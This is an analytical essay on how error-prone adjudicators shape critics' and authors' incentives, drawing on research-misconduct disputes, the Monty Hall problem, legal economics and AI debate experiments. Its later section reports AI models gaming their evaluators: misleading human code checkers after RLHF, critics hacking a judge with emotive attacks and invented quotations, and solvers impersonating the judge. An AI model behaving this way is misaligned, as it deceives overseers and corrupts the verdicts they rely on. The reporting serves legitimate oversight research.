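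According to the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), O'Toole did not allege fraud at first. Two immunologists reviewed the data with Imanishi-Kari and were satisfied. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered the matter an ordinary scientific disagreement. Three scientists appointed by the National Institutes of Health then found errors serious enough to require corrections, but no misconduct.

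Congress held hearings on the paper, and the Secret Service examined the notebooks for pages produced after the fact. The dispute was now about whether Imanishi-Kari had invented data. In October 1994, the federal Office of Research Integrity ruled that she had. The Public Health Service's *ORI Finds Researcher Guilty of Misconduct* (1994) lists 19 charges and cites a statistical analysis that supposedly showed deliberate falsification. The office proposed banning her from federal grants and contracts for ten years.

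Imanishi-Kari appealed to a panel of two members of the appeals board and one independent scientist, a virologist and immunologist. The panel heard evidence on 28 days and examined more than 70 original notebooks. For the first time, she could question the witnesses against her. In June 1996, the panel decided that the office had not proved its charges.

The panel found that the statistical analyses rested on unsupported assumptions and that the examination of the notebooks had revealed, at most, some possible anomalies. Most of the data that Imanishi-Kari was accused of fabricating were not in the *Cell* paper. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) had several times accused her of misrepresenting data without fully understanding how she had presented them. According to the *ORI Newsletter*, the decision rested largely on the panel's rejection of the Secret Service testimony.

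The office had to show that misconduct was more likely than not, so it would have lost even if the evidence had been evenly balanced. Its loss alone therefore does not show that there was no misconduct, but the panel also concluded that fabrication was an unlikely explanation for the errors and anomalies.

The reversal also did not invalidate O'Toole's original criticism, since the paper did contain errors and the authors published corrections. The appeals panel rejected the later and much stronger claim that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data. During the appeal, the office tried to broaden its charges to include bad practice and poor judgment, but the panel held it to the accusation of deliberate fabrication. Otherwise, evidence of carelessness might have counted as evidence of fraud.

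The panel complained about the sheer volume of material and wrote that the misconduct office had needed evidence that was less ambiguous, so the first ruling had not gone wrong for lack of material. Because all the experts had impressive credentials, the panel judged them by the assumptions behind their opinions. MIT News reports that accused scientists could appeal only after the government reorganised the office in 1992, following complaints that it operated as a "star chamber".

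### Quick judgments by trained people

Experts sometimes misjudge a technical dispute even when the answer is easy to check. In her *Parade* magazine column in September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining one. Vos Savant correctly wrote that the contestant should switch. Thousands of readers objected that with two doors left, the odds must be even. Many of them had doctorates, some in mathematics.

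The objection to the Monty Hall problem is invalid. In 300 games, the contestant's first choice is right about 100 times and wrong about 200 times. Whenever it is wrong, the host has to leave the car behind the other closed door, so switching wins about 200 times.

The objection would be valid if the host opened one of the other doors at random. He would then reveal the car in about 100 of the 300 games. In the remaining 200, the contestant's first choice would be right about half the time, so switching would make no difference. Some critics may have had this version in mind without realising it. Anyone could have tested the answer with three playing cards, but people have little reason to do so when they feel certain.

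In February 2026, OpenAI released proofs that an AI model had written for First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from 11 mathematicians who had solved them but kept the solutions secret. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI initially considered its proof for problem 2 likely correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, included problem 2 among at least six promising solutions "based on feedback from experts", according to The Sociable. By 20 February, six days after releasing the proofs, OpenAI had concluded that the problem 2 proof was incorrect, citing the official commentary on the problems and analysis by other mathematicians.

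OpenAI did not explain where the proof failed or what the first experts had checked, so it is unclear whether the experts missed the error or never examined the relevant step. For some problems, people had picked the best of several attempts, which may have made errors harder to notice. If all the attempts were wrong, people would tend to pick the most convincing one. OpenAI did not say whether the proof for problem 2 was chosen this way.

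The organisers' solutions probably helped to settle the matter quickly, but even experts who have a correct solution may disagree about a different proof. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits a Google DeepMind system with six correct proofs, though experts were not unanimous about one of them. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes a plan for a second round in which experts would meet for two days to grade the machines' proofs much as journal referees would.

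Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own tests, AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. Suppose that critics object to 100 proofs of this quality, and that an adjudicator upholds 90% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones. The adjudicator would accept 8 of the 80 wrong proofs and 16 of the 20 correct ones, so a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

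### What went wrong

| Dispute | Who decided first | Likely causes of the mistake | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke cancer tests | The university, after an external review | Incomplete evidence, trust in published papers, conflict of interest | 5 months after the trials resumed |
| Misreported trials | Journal editors | Misunderstood rules, conflict of interest | Most letters remained unpublished |
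| Strict ∞-groupoids | The theorem's authors | No identified mistake, reputation, judging their own work | 15 years |
| Imanishi-Kari | The office that had investigated her | Untested assumptions in expert evidence | 20 months |
| Monty Hall | Readers of the column | Misleading intuition | Varied from reader to reader |
| First Proof, problem 2 | OpenAI, with feedback from experts | Unknown | At most 6 days |

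Conflicts of interest, in a broad sense, are the most common of these causes. Voevodsky and OpenAI judged their own work, Duke judged research by its own staff, and the journals judged complaints about papers they had published. The National Academies, of which the Institute of Medicine was a part, list poor management of conflicts of interest among the failures in the Duke case. The Office of Research Integrity ruled on the results of its own investigation, though it had no paper to defend.

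People with an interest in the outcome sometimes change their minds anyway. OpenAI withdrew its claim within days, although it had reason to want another correct proof. Voevodsky's reputation was at stake both when he corrected his false lemma and when he resisted Simpson's counterexample for 15 years. How clearly a mistake is identified may therefore matter more than the adjudicator's interests. But the statisticians identified specific mistakes in the Duke data, and the university still let the trials resume.

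Other people didn't test the first decision because they deferred to someone else. Duke's committee relied on the journals, the co-authors apparently relied on one another, and mathematicians avoided a doubtful theorem without confronting its authors. Each group may have saved time by assuming that someone else had checked. In the Imanishi-Kari dispute, by contrast, the appeals panel reached a different conclusion because it examined the reasoning behind the expert opinions.

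The effort required to check best explains why Simpson's objection remained unresolved. It took another 22 years for someone to find the faulty sentence in the theorem's proof. Effort is a poor explanation for the Monty Hall letters or the mislabelled samples, which could have been checked in a few minutes.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

People know about these mistakes because someone eventually corrected or documented them, so the cases can show how adjudicators go wrong, but not how often.

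The known cases also give a distorted picture of which causes are common. Suppose adjudicators wrongly dismiss 100 valid objections, 50 for lack of evidence and 50 because the flaw would take too much work to check. Missing data often turn up later, so 40 of the first group become known, but only 5 of the second. Someone who studied the known cases would conclude that missing evidence caused 89% of the mistakes, when it caused half.

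When a dispute is wrongly decided in the critic's favour, the mistake may be especially hard to discover. A flawed paper that survives an objection stays in use, and other researchers may run into the flaw. If an author withdraws sound work because of an invalid objection, fewer people have a reason to look at it again. Imanishi-Kari could appeal the ruling against her, and she had a strong reason to because it threatened her career. When a journal rejects a paper over an invalid objection, the author will usually submit it elsewhere instead of appealing.

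The letters about misreported trials come closest to avoiding this problem, because Goldacre and colleagues followed every misreported trial they found, whether or not anyone later corrected it. If all 58 letters were valid and publishing a letter counts as upholding it, the rate at which valid criticisms were upheld (s) was 23/58, or about 40%. Both assumptions are debatable, and the rate at which invalid criticisms were upheld (f) is unknown because the team did not deliberately send any invalid letters.

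Researchers could estimate both rates by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of closed disputes with full access to the data. The sample would have to include decisions that nobody had questioned and objections that had been forgotten.

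## What adjudicator error does to critics' incentives

Critics choose which objections to file, so journals and courts don't receive a random sample of possible objections. A critic who has watched an adjudicator rule can guess which objections will succeed. An adjudicator who makes many mistakes may therefore attract worse objections as well as judging them badly.

### What a critic can expect to gain

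Suppose a critic gains R if the adjudicator upholds an objection and loses L if the adjudicator rejects it. For a human critic, R might be a bounty or credit for finding the error, and L might be a fee or a damaged reputation. For an AI critic in training, both might be points. The adjudicator upholds a share s of valid objections and a share f of invalid ones, so a valid objection earns an average of

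sR − (1 − s)L,

and an invalid one earns an average of

fR − (1 − f)L.

The difference, (s − f)(R + L), is what a critic gains by being right, and it is proportional to the adjudicator's discrimination, s − f. If s equals f, the critic gains nothing by being right, however large R and L are.

If rejected objections cost nothing (L = 0), an invalid objection is worth filing whenever f is above zero. Deterring invalid objections requires fR < (1 − f)L, and keeping valid ones worthwhile requires sR > (1 − s)L. Together, these conditions give a range for L relative to R:

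f/(1 − f) < L/R < s/(1 − s).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.4, L must be between 0.67R and 9R. The table shows the average gain from an objection for several values of L when R is 100.

| L | Valid objection | Invalid objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 40 |
| 50 | 85 | 10 |
| 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 300 | 60 | −140 |
| 1,000 | −10 | −560 |

A critic still profits from invalid objections at L = 50, but at L = 1,000 even a critic who is certain of being right does better to stay silent, because the adjudicator wrongly rejects one valid objection in ten.

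The range is wide for a good adjudicator and disappears for one who can't tell valid objections from invalid ones. The next table applies the formula to people from earlier experiments, as if they were ruling on objections.

| Who decides | s | f | Range for L/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges of human debates about short stories | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.19 to 5.25 |
| Judges of COVID-19 claims who heard one advocate | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.70 to 5.25 |
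| Judges of AI debates about detective stories | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| Courtroom judges ruling on research with planted flaws | 0.17 | 0.17 | None |

Someone who sets L also needs to know s and f, at least roughly. The expert ratings of criticisms of *Nature* papers were consistent with both an f of 0.64 and an f of 0. To deter invalid objections, L would have to be at least 1.8 times R if f is 0.64, while any L above zero would be enough if f is 0.

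Critics are also rarely certain that an objection is valid. With R and L both at 100, a critic who thinks an objection has probability q of being valid expects to gain 80q − 20(1 − q) by filing it. This is positive if q is above 0.2, so the critic would file some objections that are probably invalid. With L at 300, q would have to exceed 0.7. A loss that deters critics from filing objections they know are invalid may therefore do little to deter careless ones.

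### When a critic stops checking

A critic can often find out whether an objection is valid before filing it. The heatwave critic, for instance, could run the simulation instead of relying on a vague memory that the test assumes independence. Suppose that checking costs k and always gives the right answer, and that L is within the range above. The critic will drop any objection that turns out to be invalid, and so avoids the loss it would have caused. Checking beats filing unchecked if

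k < (1 − q)((1 − f)L − fR).

It must also cost less than the critic expects to earn from objections that pass the check:

k < q(sR − (1 − s)L).

Otherwise the critic does better by dropping the objection without checking it. The table shows the most a critic should spend on checking when R = L = 100, s = 0.9 and the objection has an even chance of being valid.

| f | Most that checking is worth |
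|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

If credit for a successful objection is worth ten hours of a critic's time, checking an objection is worth four hours when f is 0.1 and one hour when f is 0.4. When f is 0.5, an invalid objection breaks even, so the critic has no reason to check. In general, the incentive to check disappears when f reaches L/(R + L).

Confidence also reduces checking. At f = 0.4, a critic who is 90% sure of an objection should spend at most 2 on checking it, or 12 minutes in the example. This limit is sensible if the critic is right nine times out of ten, but an overconfident critic will use the same limit despite being wrong more often.

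When adjudicators reject too many valid objections, critics may give up instead of filing carelessly. If s were 0.55 and f 0.4, a critic who filed an unchecked objection with an even chance of being valid would lose 5 on average. Checking it first would be worthwhile only if the check cost less than 5. A critic whose check would cost 8 would therefore not file, and half of the objections lost this way would be valid.

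### Critics who can predict the mistakes

So far, every invalid objection has had the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 40% of the invalid objections a critic could raise sound convincing, and that the adjudicator upholds 85% of those and 10% of the others. On a random sample, f is still 0.4. But with R = L = 100, a critic gains an average of 70 by filing a convincing invalid objection and loses an average of 80 by filing an unconvincing one. A critic who can tell them apart will file only the convincing ones, so f among the filed objections will be 0.85.

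Deterring convincing invalid objections takes an L of 5.7 times R, whereas a test on random objections would suggest that 0.67 times R is enough. An L that high also deters valid objections that are hard to explain. Suppose the adjudicator upholds only 60% of the fifth of valid objections that are hardest to explain and 97.5% of the rest, which still gives an s of 0.9. Critics will raise the hardest fifth only if L is less than 1.5 times R. No single L can deter the convincing invalid objections and keep the hard-to-explain valid ones, because a loss discourages whatever the adjudicator is likely to reject.

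Critics can select this way only if they can foresee the mistakes. *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards* (Rasmusen, 1995) distinguishes court errors that a plaintiff can foresee from those he can't. A plaintiff who knows that he caused an accident himself, but that a credible witness believes otherwise, can predict the court's error. He may also know that judges sometimes stop paying attention, but this doesn't help him choose which cases to bring because he doesn't know when it will happen. Likewise, if an editor upheld 40% of invalid objections at random, critics could not raise f by choosing among them.

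f can be much higher among filed objections than in a random sample. Suppose an adjudicator upholds just 5% of invalid objections, but always the same ones. A critic who tries out 100 invalid objections on a good imitation of this adjudicator will find about five that succeed every time. If the critic files only those, f among filed objections is 1, compared with 0.05 in a random sample. People can learn an editor's weaknesses from past rulings, but an AI critic may be able to practice thousands of times against a model of the adjudicator.

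Theoretical work on debate also has to allow for people being wrong about a small share of questions without anyone knowing which. One proposed rule lets the debater attacking a claim replace the human judge's answers on up to that share of the questions. The claim then wins only if the argument for it survives whatever mistakes the judge may have made. In a dispute about an objection, the author would have this power. An objection that depended on one answer from the editor would fail, but one with several independent grounds could succeed. The rule would lower s, because some valid objections have only one ground.

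The rule also has to specify which questions the share refers to. An adjudicator may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters can steer towards unusual questions, and the adjudicator might be wrong about most of those. An allowance for error that is small compared with all possible questions may also cover every question relevant to a particular claim, and then even a correct claim would lose. Measuring the share also requires correct answers, which may be available only where a team of experts can spend much longer on a question than the adjudicator did.

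To estimate f, an editor should use the objections critics are filing now, because a test on last year's objections may be out of date once critics have studied the rulings.

### When most objections are bad

If invalid objections pay, critics will file more of them, and the share of objections that are valid will fall. Suppose L is only 50, so that an invalid objection earns an average of 10. A critic with ten valid objections earns 850. Another critic uses software to write 1,000 invalid ones at almost no cost and earns 10,000, even though the adjudicator rejects 600 of them. Only about 1% of the two critics' objections are valid.

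The harm is greater if f also rises. The table shows the share of upheld objections that are valid, with s fixed at 0.9.

| | f = 0.4 | f = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the filed objections are valid | 69% | 51% |
| One in ten is valid | 20% | 11% |

The two effects multiply. Among upheld objections, the ratio of valid to invalid falls from 2.25 at the top left of the table to about 0.12 at the bottom right.

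A larger number of objections may raise f further. An editor with ten times as many to read will have less time for each and will probably rely more on how convincing they sound, which is what the critics selected them for.

An adjudicator who notices the problem can become stricter, but this may drive away critics with valid objections. If s fell to 0.45 and f to 0.1, with R = L = 100, critics would lose an average of 10 on each valid objection, so nobody would have a financial reason to file one. People who object because they care about the subject might continue, though probably not all of them. Critics who can produce objections that still get past the stricter adjudicator would also continue, and the base rate could fall again.

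### What wrong rulings do to authors

Authors have incentives too. Suppose an author loses an amount D whenever the adjudicator upholds an objection to one of their papers. With s at 0.9, a flawed paper that attracts a valid objection costs its author an average of 0.9D. What it is worth to find the flaw before publication depends on what happens to authors of sound papers:

| Objections to sound papers | Average loss on a sound paper | Gain from having a sound paper |
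|---|---|---|
| 10% attract an invalid objection, f = 0.4 | 0.04D | 0.86D |
| All attract one, f = 0.4 | 0.40D | 0.50D |
| All attract one, f = 0.85 | 0.85D | 0.05D |

In the last row, disputes give authors almost no reason to check their work, because they will fare about the same in a dispute whether or not they check it.

Authors may also give in to objections they know are invalid. Suppose a critic demands an extra analysis that would take 40 hours, and a reply explaining why it is unnecessary would take 10. An author who replies still has to do the analysis if the editor upholds the demand. If that happens with probability f, replying takes an average of 10 + 40f hours. At f = 0.4 this is 26 hours, so replying saves time on average. At f = 0.85 it is 44 hours, so it is quicker to do the analysis without arguing. The critic may then get credit for an invalid objection that no adjudicator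 examined, and anyone who counts concessions as evidence of validity will overestimate how many objections were valid.

### What AI systems learn from verdicts

Researchers have observed something like this selection in AI models trained on judgments of the models' work. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the answers.

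In their programming experiment, ten students with Python experience judged whether programs solved a set of problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests. A pilot had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests, so during training the model earned its reward when its program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. This was a fairly close automated substitute for human approval. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgments, which had a correlation of 0.63 with one another.

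After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Wen and colleagues also had 35 people judge a model that answered reading comprehension questions and argued for its answers. These people had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Someone has to decide whether to accept a claim that an answer is correct, as with an objection, so the share of wrong answers that people accepted corresponds to f. The last two columns show how large L would have to be, relative to R, to deter such claims.

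| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After | L/R needed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs; two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Reading questions; ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.69 | 1.87 |
| Reading questions; general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.88 | 2.36 |

In all three cases, the necessary loss more than doubled. A value of L that deterred false claims before training could have rewarded them afterward.

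The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, even though the model had never seen them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but had an error that was easy to find. The trained model also wrote less readable code, so students had to rely more on their tests.

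When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general. The programming result depends on only ten students, though, and the p-value for the increase in their error rates was 0.049. The models were also small by current standards, and none acted as a critic.

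Researchers have trained critics directly in experiments with AI judges. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model solve competition mathematics problems and another criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

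As training went on, the judge rejected a growing share of the correct solutions, so f rose. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had the last word, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became less accurate, but more slowly. The solutions continued to improve, so false criticism did not stop the solver from learning. These findings come from a single set of training runs, which Wells and colleagues present as an illustration.

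Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report a better outcome with stronger models and harder problems. RLAIF replaces the human ratings in RLHF with an AI judge's. They first trained a solver without a critic. It learned to impersonate the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct.

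With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The reported statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain from the critic, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that accuracy collapsed later in training without the critic but not with it.

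The critic's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that went against the solution. In the terms of the model above, R was positive and L was zero, so objecting had a positive expected reward whenever the judge might be wrong. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It had learned to complain about ambiguous wording as well as to point out real gaps.

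Debate also needed restrictions to work. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer replies and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. The limit kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, although the solver then used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

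Two further experiments suggest why critics rewarded through verdicts learn so readily to persuade. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or stubborn. They also found that what a solver learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics. A weakness in the judge may be the same for every problem, whereas each problem needs its own solution. A critic could likewise exploit one weakness in an adjudicator across many unrelated disputes.

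It is unclear whether critics need to learn from verdicts. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) improved AI debaters by selecting the best of several attempts instead of training them. Improving the solver against an unchanging critic worked about as well as improving both. If that holds more widely, leaving the critic unchanged would avoid teaching it to exploit the judge, with little loss. But Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from unchanging critics in their preliminary experiments.

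People supplied the verdicts for an earlier critic, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors plant subtle bugs in programs and then rate several criticisms of each program. Training made CriticGPT better at finding planted bugs, and it invented fewer problems than an ordinary ChatGPT model. But critics that found more real bugs also tended to invent more problems.

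The researchers could adjust this balance. They generated 28 criticisms of each program and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + m × number of passages criticised.

m is a bonus for every additional complaint, valid or not, so raising it is much like raising R without raising L. A larger m made the criticisms more complete but also added spurious complaints. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models, because that depends on how readers respond to false complaints.

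Two of their results fit the idea that better adjudication produces better critics. Contractors agreed more about the quality of a criticism when they had a description of a known bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, according to automated rather than human ratings. When contractors checked and edited CriticGPT's criticisms before submitting them, they often deleted some of its complaints. The edited criticisms were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

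### What carries over from the economics of legal error

Economists have studied similar incentives in courts since the 1980s. Their simplest model treats obeying the law as a yes-or-no choice. Suppose obeying costs c, a violator has a probability v of having to pay a penalty S, and a law-abiding person has a probability w of having to pay it by mistake. A person who cares only about money obeys if

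c < (v − w)S.

Letting more violators go lowers v, and punishing more innocent people raises w. Both errors make obedience less attractive. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) attributes this result to Png and to Polinsky and Shavell. It applies directly to critics, for whom obeying means checking before filing, and to authors, for whom it means checking before publishing. In each case the reward for care shrinks as s falls or f rises.

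The result changes when people choose how careful to be. Drivers who fear that a court will set the safe speed too low may drive more slowly than they should, because the slower they drive, the less likely a penalty is. Authors may similarly add unnecessary analyses and caveats to make an invalid objection less likely to succeed. According to Schwartz, the incentive to take too much care usually outweighs the incentive to take too little, unless decisions vary a great deal.

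Whether people take excessive care also depends on which harms they are liable for. Schwartz recounts an example in which a cricket ground should have a ten-foot fence but courts wrongly demand eleven feet. If an owner with a lower fence has to pay for every injury, an eleven-foot fence is attractive because it removes all liability. If the owner pays only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, the extra foot costs more than it saves, and the owner builds the ten-foot fence despite the courts' mistake. A journal that only asks authors to correct the disputed test is similar to a court that limits liability in this way. A journal that rejects the whole paper over a single upheld objection gives authors a stronger reason to take excessive precautions.

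Legal economists value accuracy largely for its effect on behaviour. In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study why reducing errors is worthwhile and how errors affect the best size and probability of penalties. Unlike a legislature setting a fine, a journal has little control over how a failed objection affects a critic's reputation. *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) adds that more accurate courts encourage people to learn about risks before they act, but can't influence people who can't know what harm they might cause. Similarly, a more accurate editor would encourage critics to check their objections only if they are able to. Accuracy would still have a value that the courtroom model leaves out, because other researchers who use the disputed work need the ruling to be right.

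The expense or effort of bringing a case also matters in both settings. Victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the lawsuit costs, so a defendant can avoid liability by making lawsuits unprofitable. Schwartz describes defendants who do this by taking more care, which at least prevents harm. Authors can instead withhold data or code, which is worse because it makes an objection harder to prepare without improving the paper. Unlabelled data had that effect in the dispute over the Duke cancer tests.

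Rasmusen's analysis is the closest to the problem of selected objections, because he asks how a court should respond when it knows that plaintiffs choose their cases strategically. Suppose 60% of victims suffered $10,000 in damage, 30% suffered $20,000 and 10% suffered $30,000. The court's measurement is $10,000 too high in 20% of cases, $10,000 too low in another 20%, and otherwise correct. If the court measures $20,000, it may be right, but it may also have overestimated one of the many $10,000 losses. The average true loss in such cases is about $16,900, so the court should award less than it measured. An editor who finds an objection convincing should be similarly cautious if most objections of that kind are invalid. But an editor can't scale down a ruling the way a court can reduce an award, and has to ask for stronger evidence instead.

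In Rasmusen's model, a court can also learn from the fact that a plaintiff filed a case. If plaintiffs know their true losses but can't foresee the court's mistakes, those with large losses are more likely to sue. Filing is then a sign of a real loss, and a court that measures a small one should raise its award. If plaintiffs can foresee exactly what the court will measure, they decide whether to sue on that basis alone, and the court learns nothing new from the filing.

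An editor can apply the same reasoning to critics. When a statistician who has never dealt with the journal complains about the heatwave test, the complaint is some evidence of a problem, since the statistician would expect the editor to reject a bad objection. The same complaint from someone who has tried out many objections on an imitation of the editor is evidence only that the editor is likely to uphold it.
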